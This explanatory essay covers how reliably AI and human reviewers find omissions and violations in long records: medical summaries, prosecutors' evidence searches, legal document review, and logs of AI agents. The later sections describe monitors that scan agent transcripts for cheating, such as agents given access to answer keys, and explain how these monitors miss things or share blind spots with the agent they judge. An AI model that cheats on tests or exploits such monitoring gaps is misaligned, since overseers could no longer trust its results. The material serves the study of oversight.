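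Stanford's physicians thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers attribute the gap to checking a draft feeling like less effort than writing one. The Home Office's 23-minute saving is also based on caseworkers' own reports, so the real saving could be smaller.

People also disagree about how much checking an output needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI to transcribe and summarise meetings. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the social workers accepted full responsibility for the results, but their views on the tools' accuracy and the need for oversight varied widely. The authorities mostly evaluated efficiency and paid less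 attention to the effect on people receiving care. The interviews suggest that social workers can apply a rule such as "a social worker checks every note" very differently, even within the same office, though interviews can't measure how many errors got through.

### Which aids help

Links from each statement to its source make checking faster. NYU Langone and Epic added them after the study there, and Subramanian and Rosner call them a key feature for busy clinicians. The Home Office left source references out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. Links should help most with invented statements, since a reviewer who follows the link can see that the source doesn't support the claim. They should also help with wrong abbreviations, if the reviewer has a reason to click.

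Links from the summary to the record do little to help reviewers catch omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to click on. It might help more if the software highlighted every passage in the record that the summary cites. A reviewer scrolling through the record would then see, for example, that a whole letter from the allergy clinic had gone unused. NYU Langone's study ended before the links were added, so it provides no estimate of how many more errors they help doctors catch.

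The software could show reviewers a list of the records the model did not receive, drawn from its own log rather than from the model's account of what it read. Yesil Science reported that one hospital tool used a mean of only 5.8% of the available notes, so a full list could run to hundreds of entries that nobody would read. Grouping the entries would make the list usable, for example "not read: all clinic letters before 2023, 14 scanned documents". The evidence that such a list would help reviewers is indirect. Language models found missing lines much more easily when a marker showed each gap, and people would probably benefit in the same way. The list would not reveal facts that the model received and then left out.

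A second reader can catch that kind of omission by reading the record and listing its important facts before seeing the summary, then comparing the two. Someone who reads the summary first may look only for what it mentions. A language model can do the second reading more cheaply, but it may overlook the same things as the first model, and even the best method for checking clinical notes missed almost two-thirds of the notes that had omissions.

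Two readings also allow an organisation to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of summaries, another finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the second one's 10 are probably about half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different errors, so an estimated four or so remain. This estimate assumes that an error one reviewer catches is no easier than average for the other to catch. Reviewers tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so the number left is usually higher than estimated.

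Reading every record twice would take more time than most summaries save. An organisation could read twice only a random sample and the records behind decisions where an omission could do serious damage, such as an asylum refusal. For the rest, it could rely on links and lists of unread documents.

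## Oversight tasks that require the whole record

A reviewer can prove that a file contains an unapproved payment by pointing to one page, but proving that it contains none requires reviewing every page. The second finding is only as reliable as the reading of the whole file.

Much oversight work ends in a negative finding. An auditor reports no sign of fraud, or a prosecutor tells a court that the defence has received everything it is entitled to. A safety investigator may conclude that nobody reported a fault before an accident. Companies that use AI agents want similar assurance from the agents' logs, for example that an agent never opened a file it had no permission to read.

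### What a clean report is worth

The value of a clean report depends mainly on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the probability that the reviewer flags a record that contains a problem. It also depends on how common problems are and, to a lesser extent, on the reviewer's specificity, which is the share of problem-free records that the reviewer passes.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files contain a violation and that specificity is 95%, so the reviewer passes 855 of the 900 clean files. With a sensitivity of 90%, the reviewer also passes ten files that contain a violation. That makes 865 clean reports, of which ten, or 1.2%, are wrong. With a sensitivity of 50%, 50 of 905 clean reports are wrong, or 5.5%. In general, if p is the share of files with a violation, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance of a violation after a clean report is

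p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c)

Both reviewers lower the risk from the original 10%, but the weaker one removes less than half of it. Overall accuracy obscures this difference, because the reviewers judge 94.5% and 90.5% of the files correctly, while a program that passed every file without opening it would score 90%. Eliminating the weaker reviewer's false alarms, which means raising its specificity from 95% to 100%, would lower the risk after a clean report only from 5.5% to 5.3%.

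The share of files that contain a violation matters more. If it were 30%, as it might be in an office that reviews only files someone has complained about, 18% of the weaker reviewer's clean reports would be wrong.

Each of the failures described so far lowers sensitivity. The table starts with the 90% reviewer and adds the failures one at a time, assuming each makes the reviewer miss a fifth of the violations it would otherwise have reported.

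| Failure added | Example from an audit of payments | Sensitivity (%) | Clean reports that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90 | 1.2 |
| Part of the record never reaches the model | The invoice is in a scanned annex | 72 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy falls with length | The model misses a line on page 900 | 58 | 4.7 |
| An outdated fact wins | The model relies on an approval that a manager later withdrew | 46 | 5.9 |
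| The model misses a contradiction | The invoice lists goods that the delivery log shows never arrived | 37 | 6.9 |
| Silent omission | The model notices the payment but leaves it out of its report | 29 | 7.6 |

The one-fifth losses are invented, and some measured losses are larger. GPT-4o found only about half of the contradictions planted in documents a few pages long. Low coverage alone can make a clean report almost worthless. If the software sends the model 8% of a file and a violation is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the model can catch at most 8% of violations, and at least 9.7% of clean reports will have missed one.

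### Findings that depend on many items

Some violations show up only when several records are read together. A manager might avoid a spending limit by splitting one purchase into ten invoices, and an auditor would then need all ten to show that the total exceeded the limit. If a model has a 90% chance of finding each invoice, independently of the others, it has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of finding all ten. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of finding each one.

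However, the errors are probably not independent. They tend to cluster within a file, and if all ten invoices are in the same unread annex, the model misses them together. In the extreme case, it finds either all ten or none, and it has the full set 90% of the time. Errors can also make full sets rarer than independence would predict. GPT-4o, for example, tended to report one contradiction and stop. A model that always missed exactly one of the ten invoices would average 90% recall but never find the full set. A model with 90% recall per item could therefore produce complete findings anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, and only a test that scores whole findings can narrow that range.

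### Evidence that could help the defence

US prosecutors must give the defense any important evidence they hold that favors the accused. The rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court case in which prosecutors had hidden another man's confession from a defendant who was then sentenced to death. It covers exculpatory evidence, which points toward innocence, and impeachment evidence, which gives a reason to doubt a prosecution witness. A prosecutor who tells the court that no such evidence remains undisclosed is making a negative finding about the whole file.

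Jenia Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers about AI for an article forthcoming in the *American Criminal Law Review*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), even routine cases now involve gigabytes of video, audio and text, and AI can save both sides time. It can also make analysis less accurate, compromise client confidentiality and lead to unfairness. The lawyers described using AI cautiously, for tasks where they saw little risk or where human review could reduce it.

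A search for exculpatory evidence is a poor match for that policy because the stakes are high and a person can check a negative result only by going through the material again. Turner warns that a prosecutor who relies uncritically on AI that misses such evidence can violate the defendant's right to due process and cause a wrongful conviction. A defence lawyer who defers too much to AI may be giving constitutionally inadequate representation. She argues for stricter regulation, and for public investment to make reliable tools widely available.

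AI could also find evidence that people would miss. An article published by the American Bar Association (2026) makes this case for technology-assisted review, in which lawyers mark some documents as relevant or not and a machine-learning program uses those examples to classify the rest. According to the article, this method has long been proven faster and more accurate than human reviewers in civil lawsuits, and validated tools with disclosed methods will speed up the search for exculpatory evidence.

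The software's track record in civil cases may not carry over to the search for evidence that helps the defense. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Suppression*, explain that incriminating documents often resemble each other. Emails about one crime may use the same code word, date from the same few weeks and involve the same small group of people, so once a lawyer marks one of them, the software can find the others. But an email that supports an alibi and one that reveals a witness's bias may have nothing in common with each other or with the incriminating emails.

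High overall recall can hide the fact that a search missed every document of one kind. Suppose a seized hard drive holds 1,000 incriminating emails and ten that help the defence. A team that finds all the incriminating emails but none of the ten has found 99% of the relevant documents, and might reasonably stop searching.

Hartline and colleagues simulated this kind of search on artificial data. The software either hid exculpatory material or helped to find it, depending on how the evidence was distributed and how they set up the software. For some distributions, separate searches for incriminating and exculpatory evidence worked better than a single search for both. Searching separately also makes the team less likely to stop once it has enough for a conviction. When reviewers came across exculpatory documents but didn't mark them as relevant, there was an extreme risk that the software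 would surface no more of them. The researchers used neither real case files nor commercial software, and they don't estimate how often any of this happens in practice.

Outsiders have few ways to catch such a miss. In civil cases, one side sometimes gives the other a sample of the documents its software rejected. Prosecutors may be entitled to withhold much of that material until later in the case, so they may not agree to the same check. If the prosecution holds the only copy of a document, even a diligent defence lawyer won't find it. Evidence can go undisclosed without bad faith. Hartline and colleagues cite a study of 386 court rulings from 2004 to 2022, which found that, among violations of the *Brady* rule that came to light, 42% were unintentional.

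Invented facts are easier to catch than omissions, as in summaries. CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* reports on made-up facts that allegedly ended up in a California district attorney's criminal cases.

The law gives prosecutors only a partial incentive to search thoroughly. They must disclose evidence favorable to the defendant if the police know about it, even if the prosecutors themselves don't. Courts haven't settled whether prosecutors break this rule when the evidence is on a seized drive and nobody has seen it. Hartline and colleagues argue that prosecutors should be liable in that case too, which would give them a reason to choose software that finds more of this evidence.

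### How prosecutors use AI review

Hartline and colleagues report that prosecutors regularly use technology-assisted review. The US Justice Department and parts of the Department of Homeland Security use RelativityOne, a common product of this kind. Some products now include language models, which so far only supplement the older classifiers. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, reports that prosecutors' offices around the country also use AI to manage evidence and to review old convictions for possible resentencing.

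Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use AI to search body-camera recordings, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, from October 2026. District Attorney Sim Gill gave the example of five officers at a 45-minute call, whose cameras would record almost four hours of video. The software makes searchable transcripts and directs lawyers to moments that may matter. "So now I'm going to go put eyes on that myself," Gill said. His check covers only the moments the software selected, so it won't reveal anything an officer says elsewhere in the video that helps the defendant.

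Simpler software has already caused failures of this kind in Britain. In February 2026, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in England and Wales, dropped its case against two former London Mining executives and a consultant. It had charged them in 2023 with conspiring to bribe an official in Sierra Leone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the SFO's old document-search software had missed nearly 600,000 items. Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026) reports that the discovery led to a review of 20 other cases.

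An earlier problem was how the old software matched words. According to a commentary in the Law Gazette, to find a document in which "bribe" came at the end of a sentence, the SFO had to search for "bribe." with the full stop. Some SFO staff apparently knew this, but nobody told the defence lawyers whom the office had asked to propose search terms. An empty search result would have looked to those lawyers like evidence that no matching documents existed.

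The Serious Fraud Office identified 66 past convictions to recheck because of the old system. HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 annual report* notes that the office completed the review in March 2026 and found nothing that cast doubt on them. This is reassuring, but it is another negative finding, so its reliability depends on how thorough the recheck was.

Language models did not cause these faults, and a better search tool might have avoided them. The faults also give reason to doubt that errors are independent across cases as well as within them, since one fault can affect every file an office handles. The SFO plans to invest in more technology-assisted review and AI, according to New Law Journal's *Technology push to assist in capture of fraudsters & fakers* (2026). The law firm Peters & Peters points out that a defence lawyer challenging a disclosure decision may now need to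 know what examples a classifier learned from, how staff instructed a language model, and whether a person made the final decision.

### Logs of AI agents

Agents produce records faster than anyone can read them. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators can reliably infer less about an agent as test runs get longer. A final score doesn't reveal which approaches the agent abandoned or whether it tried to cheat, and few experts have time to read the full log. Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators can't repeat them often enough to tell whether a behavior is typical or a one-off. Even when they see a pattern, it may come from the software around the model rather than the model.

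In one example, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. This single run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents, which are helpers that the main agent starts and assigns tasks to. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all, and it would fill a million-token context window about 13 times.

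Transect, the team's open-source software, displays such a run as a timeline. It extracts recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, directly from the log. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each step, and every label links to the text it describes. Here, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context, and the report displayed the most common label for each output.

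Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", and none were labelled "analysis design". The agent may have done little of either, or the method may have missed thinking that was spread thinly across many steps, because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Similarly, if an investigator wanted to know whether an agent had ever looked at files without permission, a timeline with no label for this would be only weak evidence that it hadn't.

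The 580 labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although sub-agents produced most of the tokens. The software classified the sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. A separate analysis found 922 cases in which one agent session used a file that another had written, but couldn't establish the purpose of 558 of them. The researchers suggest that extracting more of the commands and messages from the log would fill some of these gaps.

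Repeated judgements can agree and still be wrong. All five labels matched for 82% of the outputs, but they came from the same model, which could make the same mistake five times. That model also ran the agent, so the agent and its judge could share blind spots. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement measures consistency, and that testing whether the labels are correct requires an independent check, such as labels from human experts. Results on short logs may also not hold for long ones. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found that two of seven models from 2024 and 2025 judged short artificial sessions almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on long ones.

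Transect makes a 13-million-token run searchable, but it is more useful for showing that an agent did something than for showing that it didn't. A reviewer who sees a suspicious label can open the original text in seconds and decide whether the label is right. An evaluator who reports that the agent never did something still relies on labels that nobody has checked against the whole log.

### Records of what a company's AI did

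A reviewer can't establish what an agent did or didn't do if nobody kept the log. On 3 December, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI, which the government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". A compliance program is a company's system for preventing and detecting crime by its staff, and the program's quality can influence whether prosecutors bring charges.

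*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum in which Attorney General Todd Blanche directed prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the AI system did. Suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation starts.

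The memorandum singles out zero data retention, where the AI provider doesn't store the text sent to a model or its replies. Companies often have good reasons for it, such as privacy law. It tells prosecutors to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company could keep its own copy of every instruction and action. Without that copy, it might be able to prove that an agent sent a particular email, because the recipient has it, but would struggle to prove that the agent sent no others.

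The DOJ guidance creates no new legal duties. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes it as requiring no particular "technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure". Unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. A company can get credit for detecting misconduct early enough to fix and report it, which gives companies a reason to keep logs and search them for problems.

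### When nobody would otherwise read the file

Comparing a model with a perfect reader sets too high a standard, because often nobody reads the whole file. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Braun, Wright and Turner, 2025) measured this in 64,413 felony cases that closed between 2018 and 2020 in four Texas counties. Prosecutors there have to share nearly all their evidence through an online system, which logs whether the defence lawyer opens or downloads anything.

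*Neglected Discovery* (Turner et al., 2024) found that defence lawyers never opened any of the evidence files in 4% to 27% of cases, depending on the county, or about 15% overall when weighted by the number of cases. Between 36% and 61% of the lawyers had at least one such case. The true share of unread evidence must be higher, because a case counted as opened if the lawyer downloaded just one of many files, even without reading it. Lawyers interviewed for the study blamed the volume of material, heavy caseloads and low pay, among other causes. Some clients also wanted a quick resolution.

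People who read the evidence can still fail to disclose it. Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* recounts a murder case in which a prosecutor set a video recording aside and told the jury it didn't exist. Prosecutors dismissed the charge in December 2025, after the defendant had spent about 11 years in custody. A model that listed every recording in the file could have made it harder to conceal the video.

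Even a model that finds only 50% of the relevant items helps if nobody would otherwise have opened the file. But people who would have read the file may stop doing so, which can make the overall result worse. Suppose defense lawyers read the evidence in 85% of cases and find 80% of the favorable items when they do. They then find 68% overall. If the model reads only the other 15% of files, the total rises to 75.5%. If every lawyer relies on the model instead of reading, the total falls to 50%.

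The same reasoning applies to agent logs, where the realistic alternative to a model is a final score and a few spot checks. Using a model there makes sense as long as people don't skip the spot checks because its reports are clean. A lawyer or evaluator also needs to know what a clean report is based on, which "No violations found" doesn't show. A better report would include the fact that the model received 1,180 of the 1,200 documents and couldn't read the other 20 because they were poor scans, along with its 70% detection rate for violations in a test on complete files of similar length. With the same 10% starting risk and 95% specificity, a clean report from a model with 70% sensitivity would leave a 3.4% chance of a violation, and the 20 unreadable scans would raise it further until somebody checked them.

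## How to test a system on long records

Testers need to know what a long file contains to calculate a system's detection rate on it. They can read the file, which takes hours, or add something to it themselves and check whether the system reports it. Either method can make a system look better than it is.

### The same question with and without the record

Xiang and colleagues used a paired design for their pregnancy charts, asking the same questions once with only the evidence and once with the full record. To build such a test, the tester picks a question, marks the documents that answer it, and removes everything dated after the time the question refers to, so that later notes can't reveal the outcome.

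Using the same questions in both conditions makes the result more precise. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly from the evidence alone and 130 from the full record, a loss of ten points. With two separate sets of 200 questions, the margin of error on that loss would be about nine points. If the same 200 questions were used both times, and 30 went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the margin would be about six points. Because errors cluster within patients, Xiang and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole patients rather than single questions.

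The tester can use a third version, the full record with a list of the relevant documents, to measure how much of the short version's benefit comes from showing the model which facts matter. If accuracy recovers, the model's main problem was finding those documents. The result also depends on who marked the evidence. A tester who overlooked the 2022 letter in the penicillin file would count "allergic" as the correct answer.

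### Planting and deleting

Testers can avoid reading a whole chart by editing it so that they know the correct output in advance. They might insert a sentence about a difficult intubation and check whether it appears in the summary, or alter one of two matching statements to create a contradiction. They can also delete every document that answers a question and check whether the model replies that the record doesn't contain the answer. Testers can choose the type of item, its position and the length of the chart. The unaltered chart is the control, because a model that reports a contradiction in both versions hasn't detected the planted one.

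Planted items, such as the *Harry Potter* lines that Fu and colleagues inserted into computer code, are often easier to find than real ones. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built "scanners", language models that read transcripts (logs of what an AI agent did during a test) and flag flaws in the test, such as an answer key the agent could open. To get examples, they gave some agents the answers. When they also told an agent to reveal that it had the answers, the scanners almost always flagged the flaw. Agents without that instruction often ignored the answers and did the work honestly, so their transcripts contained little to find. The team used planted examples only to develop the scanners and measured the scanners' performance on unaltered transcripts.

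Changing a chart for a test can also have side effects. Deleting a note that states a fact may leave copies of that fact elsewhere in the chart. A planted penicillin allergy can conflict with a medication table that shows the patient taking amoxicillin a week later, so the system has to resolve a contradiction when the test was only meant to check whether it could find the allergy. Someone other than the person who made the change should check each altered chart.

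### Expert checklists

A checklist defines what an output must contain, so evaluators can use it to measure omissions that nobody planted. Dou and colleagues took their 26-item checklist for lawsuits from *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), which provides checklists for 11 tasks in fields from law to chemistry. Experts spent more than ten hours writing the lawsuit list. For summaries of medical reviews, Dou and colleagues had a biology student spend eight hours adapting published guidelines into a 29-item list.

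Counting how many items a system fills in can miss most of its failures, because a filled-in item can still be wrong. Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models from early 2025 or before. The models produced some content for over 67% of the required items, but the best one had an average F1 of only 26.8%.

No list covers everything, as the experts' lawsuit summaries showed. Testers must also decide whether to show the model the list. If staff will ask for "a summary" in daily use, a test that gives the model 26 definitions will probably overstate its recall.

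### Checking each claim against the record

Another method starts from the system's output. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to split both a summary and the patient's notes into simple statements, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." For each statement in the summary, a search retrieved up to 50 related facts from the notes, and the model labelled the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

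To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three of them judged each statement, and the team settled disagreements to produce a final answer. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact matched the final answer for up to 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of simple statements. The clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of whole sentences and 88.5% of simple statements. Most of the statements in these summaries were supported by the patients' records, so a judge that approved everything would also have scored well. VeriFact did better when it retrieved more facts and was still improving at 50, which suggests that some of its errors came from evidence the search missed.

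This method detects invented statements but not omitted facts. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total number of statements in the summary, so omitted facts aren't counted. A summary with 18 supported statements out of 20 scores 90%. If the model deletes the two unsupported statements and ten of the supported ones, the score rises to 100%, although the summary is much less useful. Measuring omission requires starting with a list of required facts and checking whether the summary includes each one, as Fox and colleagues did in their test on clinical notes.

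VeriFact also assumes the record is true. Two entries in the penicillin file support the statement "The patient is allergic to penicillin", so it might well pass. Chung and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Splitting a text into separate claims can also cause errors. One summary listed several tests and then several findings, and the model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eyes.

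### Repeated runs

Running the same input several times, with the settings staff will use, measures how much of a result is due to chance. It also shows whether a model with 70% recall finds the same 70% of items every time or finds each item in 70% of runs. Combining three runs would raise recall to about 97% in the second case but add nothing in the first. A model that always misses the same items could also look reliable because its results are consistent, even if it omits a kidney transplant from every summary.

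Mohl and colleagues compared transcript scanners based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the transcripts in which the agent had access to the answers, GPT-5.4 caught 70% and Sonnet caught 42%. Accepting a flag from either scanner caught 75%, compared with the 83% expected if their errors were independent. The margin of error includes 83%, but two models that read the same text will probably miss some of the same things. Accepting either flag also increased false alarms, from 16% of sound transcripts with GPT-5.4 alone to 20%.

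### How many transcripts to check

Mohl and colleagues' paper, from July 2026, also works out how many transcripts somebody must review before a clean result means anything. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation and the reviewer catches half of them, each randomly chosen transcript has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of producing a detection. The chance that n transcripts produce none is 0.975ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 119. So a reviewer who checks 119 transcripts has a 95% chance of at least one detection. A perfect reviewer needs only 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. In general, if p is the share of transcripts with a violation and s is the reviewer's sensitivity,

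n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

The required number grows quickly as the rate to be ruled out gets smaller.

| Violation rate to rule out | Transcripts for a perfect reviewer | Transcripts for a reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For 2.5%, the paper gives 99 and 199, which are too low. Those numbers are correct for a rate of 3%.

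The calculation assumes that somebody confirms every flag and that the reviewer is equally likely to miss any violation. If a reviewer catches half of all violations because it recognises forged signatures but never split invoices, clean transcripts are not evidence against split invoices, however many it reviews. A clean sample also only puts an upper limit on the rate of violations, so it can't rule out rare ones. If one of 1,000 transcripts contains a violation, even a perfect reviewer that checks 59 at random has a 94% chance of missing it.

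Estimating how common violations are takes more work. With 200 transcripts and a reviewer who catches 80% of violations, the margin of error is about five percentage points if the true rate is 10%, and eight if it is 40%. Measuring the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of violations they catch) is even harder, because only transcripts that contain violations can be used. With 100 of those and a true sensitivity of 85%, the margin is seven points (the paper's figure of 8.5 is wrong). If 10% of transcripts contain violations, finding those 100 would mean reading about 1,000.

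To reduce the number of transcripts people had to read, Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately and then weighted the results. For example, suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find violations in 40 of the flagged transcripts and two of the unflagged. In this sample, the scanner caught 40 of 42 violations, or 95%. But people checked half of the flagged transcripts and only 50 of the 900 unflagged ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 80 catches and 36 misses, so the sensitivity is 80/116, or 69%. This estimate is rough, since two misses in 50 are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 39% to 95%. Measured this way, the sensitivity of the real scanners ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

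### The elusion test

Lawyers have long checked unread documents in a similar way. In technology-assisted review, people read the documents that the software ranks highest, and the rest go onto a discard pile. For an elusion test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the pile. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate, and

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × size of the discard pile)

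If a team found 8,000 relevant documents and 1% of the 90,000 documents it discarded are also relevant, it missed about 900. Its recall is therefore 8,000/8,900, or about 90%.

This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. If a reviewer finds 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the elusion rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%. The pile could therefore hold about 500 to 1,480 relevant documents, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, applies the same method to another example and gets a range of 83% to 99%.

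The test's main weakness is that it treats the human reviewers' decisions as correct, and a larger sample can't fix that. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in a sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
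| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last row and gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three rows gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The elusion test does not sample the 300,000 relevant documents that the reviewers read and rejected.

The gap can be just as large in practice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) found that elusion tests gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates. In one comparison that ACEDS quotes, the elusion test put recall at 91%, while sampling every group put it at 55%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on what defendants hand over, but the software companies give similar advice. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends that users who aren't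 sure which test to choose sample from all documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), which has three authors from Relativity, recommends a single sample from the whole collection when a review combines several methods. Judges in two large US cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, rejected plans that relied on elusion samples alone.

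A hospital testing a retrieval system could check a sample of the passages that the search didn't send to the model, to find what the search missed. It could also sample passages that the model received but didn't use, to see whether any of them should have been used.

### Recall in recent legal reviews

Two recent studies tested Relativity's aiR for Review, a generative AI tool, on legal documents. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), the tool reached 89% recall and 85% precision on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter, but it was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue.

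In June 2026, some of the same lawyers published a larger study through the law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that aiR found 87.7% of these (95% interval: 77.9% to 94.2%), with a precision of 28.6%. A team of contract lawyers using older machine-learning software found 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%), with a precision of 39.2%. The older software's own elusion test had estimated recall at 100%.

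Cormack and Grossman argue the comparison is unfair because the lawyers could reject documents the older software had found, while nobody filtered aiR's results. They recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools.

| Who makes the final decision | aiR recall (%) | Older software recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The contract lawyers | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| The software | 87.7 | 97.2 |

The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could score above 66% when the lawyers made the final decisions. The older software's 97.2% is less impressive because it had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two approaches are comparable. They also report that a method of their own matched aiR after learning from 2,000 documents that the contract lawyers had labelled.

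Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*, an article for a legal technology magazine, that the AI review took one lawyer 18 hours, while the other review took 24 people 1,123 hours.

aiR's precision may have been lower in the opioid study than in the other study because only 7% of the opioid documents were relevant, not because the tool did worse on them. Its precision there implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. If half of the collection had been relevant, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 84%.

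The results may not transfer to other cases, since the opioid lawsuits were widely reported and Redgrave keeps its instructions to the model confidential. The tool labelled each document separately, and Cameron points out that every result is a yes-or-no label and that nobody tested a summary or a chronology. A recall of 88% on single documents is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can connect facts across a long file.

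### When the judge or the answer key is wrong

An LLM judge's agreement with people is better evidence of its accuracy than its agreement with another LLM judge, because two LLM judges can make the same mistake. Researchers often defend an LLM judge with the second kind of evidence. Ruan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely on checklist items, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.89 on four tasks.

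Dou and colleagues spent 160 hours collecting human judgements to test their AI judges at each step. In one step, the judge had to decide whether two values were the same, one contained the other, or they differed. GPT-5 agreed with people on 56.7% of these comparisons and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B on 74.0%, although GPT-5 was the best at extracting the values. On writing style, no judge agreed with people much more than chance would predict. A hospital should therefore test its judge on the exact task it will perform rather than rely on the model's general reputation.

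Once a judge's error rates are known, they can correct its results. If a judge has sensitivity s and specificity c,

true rate = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In Mohl and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.4 scanner for answer access had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. If it flagged 20% of a new set of transcripts, correcting for those error rates would give a true rate of about 7%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same on the new transcripts, and the scanners' performance varied a lot from one set to another.

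Human answer keys are unreliable too. The overlap between two reviewers is the number of documents both consider relevant divided by the number that at least one does. It was 0.32 for the expert and the contract lawyers in the opioid study. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which it was between 0.16 and 0.35 for different professionals. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between the two sets of judgments was only 0.60 to 0.81. In Chung and colleagues' data, clinicians disagreed most about the statements the test was meant to catch. When at least one clinician labelled a statement "not supported", agreement was about a third, which is what a two-to-one split would give.

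Seeing an AI's output can also lead experts to change the labels used to grade it. After the expert in the opioid study finished, the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to "borderline". Cameron calculates that he had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, but adds that the AI may have persuaded him without being right. Nobody challenged him on the documents he had marked relevant. Mohl and colleagues' human graders could also see the scanners' output during the final test, which may have raised the measured agreement.

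Ratings of overall quality don't require an answer key, but they get less reliable as records grow. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians rate summaries on nine qualities, which took about ten minutes per summary. Their combined ratings were reliable, but the physicians disagreed more about whether a summary was thorough when the notes were longer, and the typical patient's notes were only about 3,000 words long. An answer key for a long record is better when two people write it separately, before either has seen the model's output, and a third settles their differences. The test report should include how often the first two agreed.

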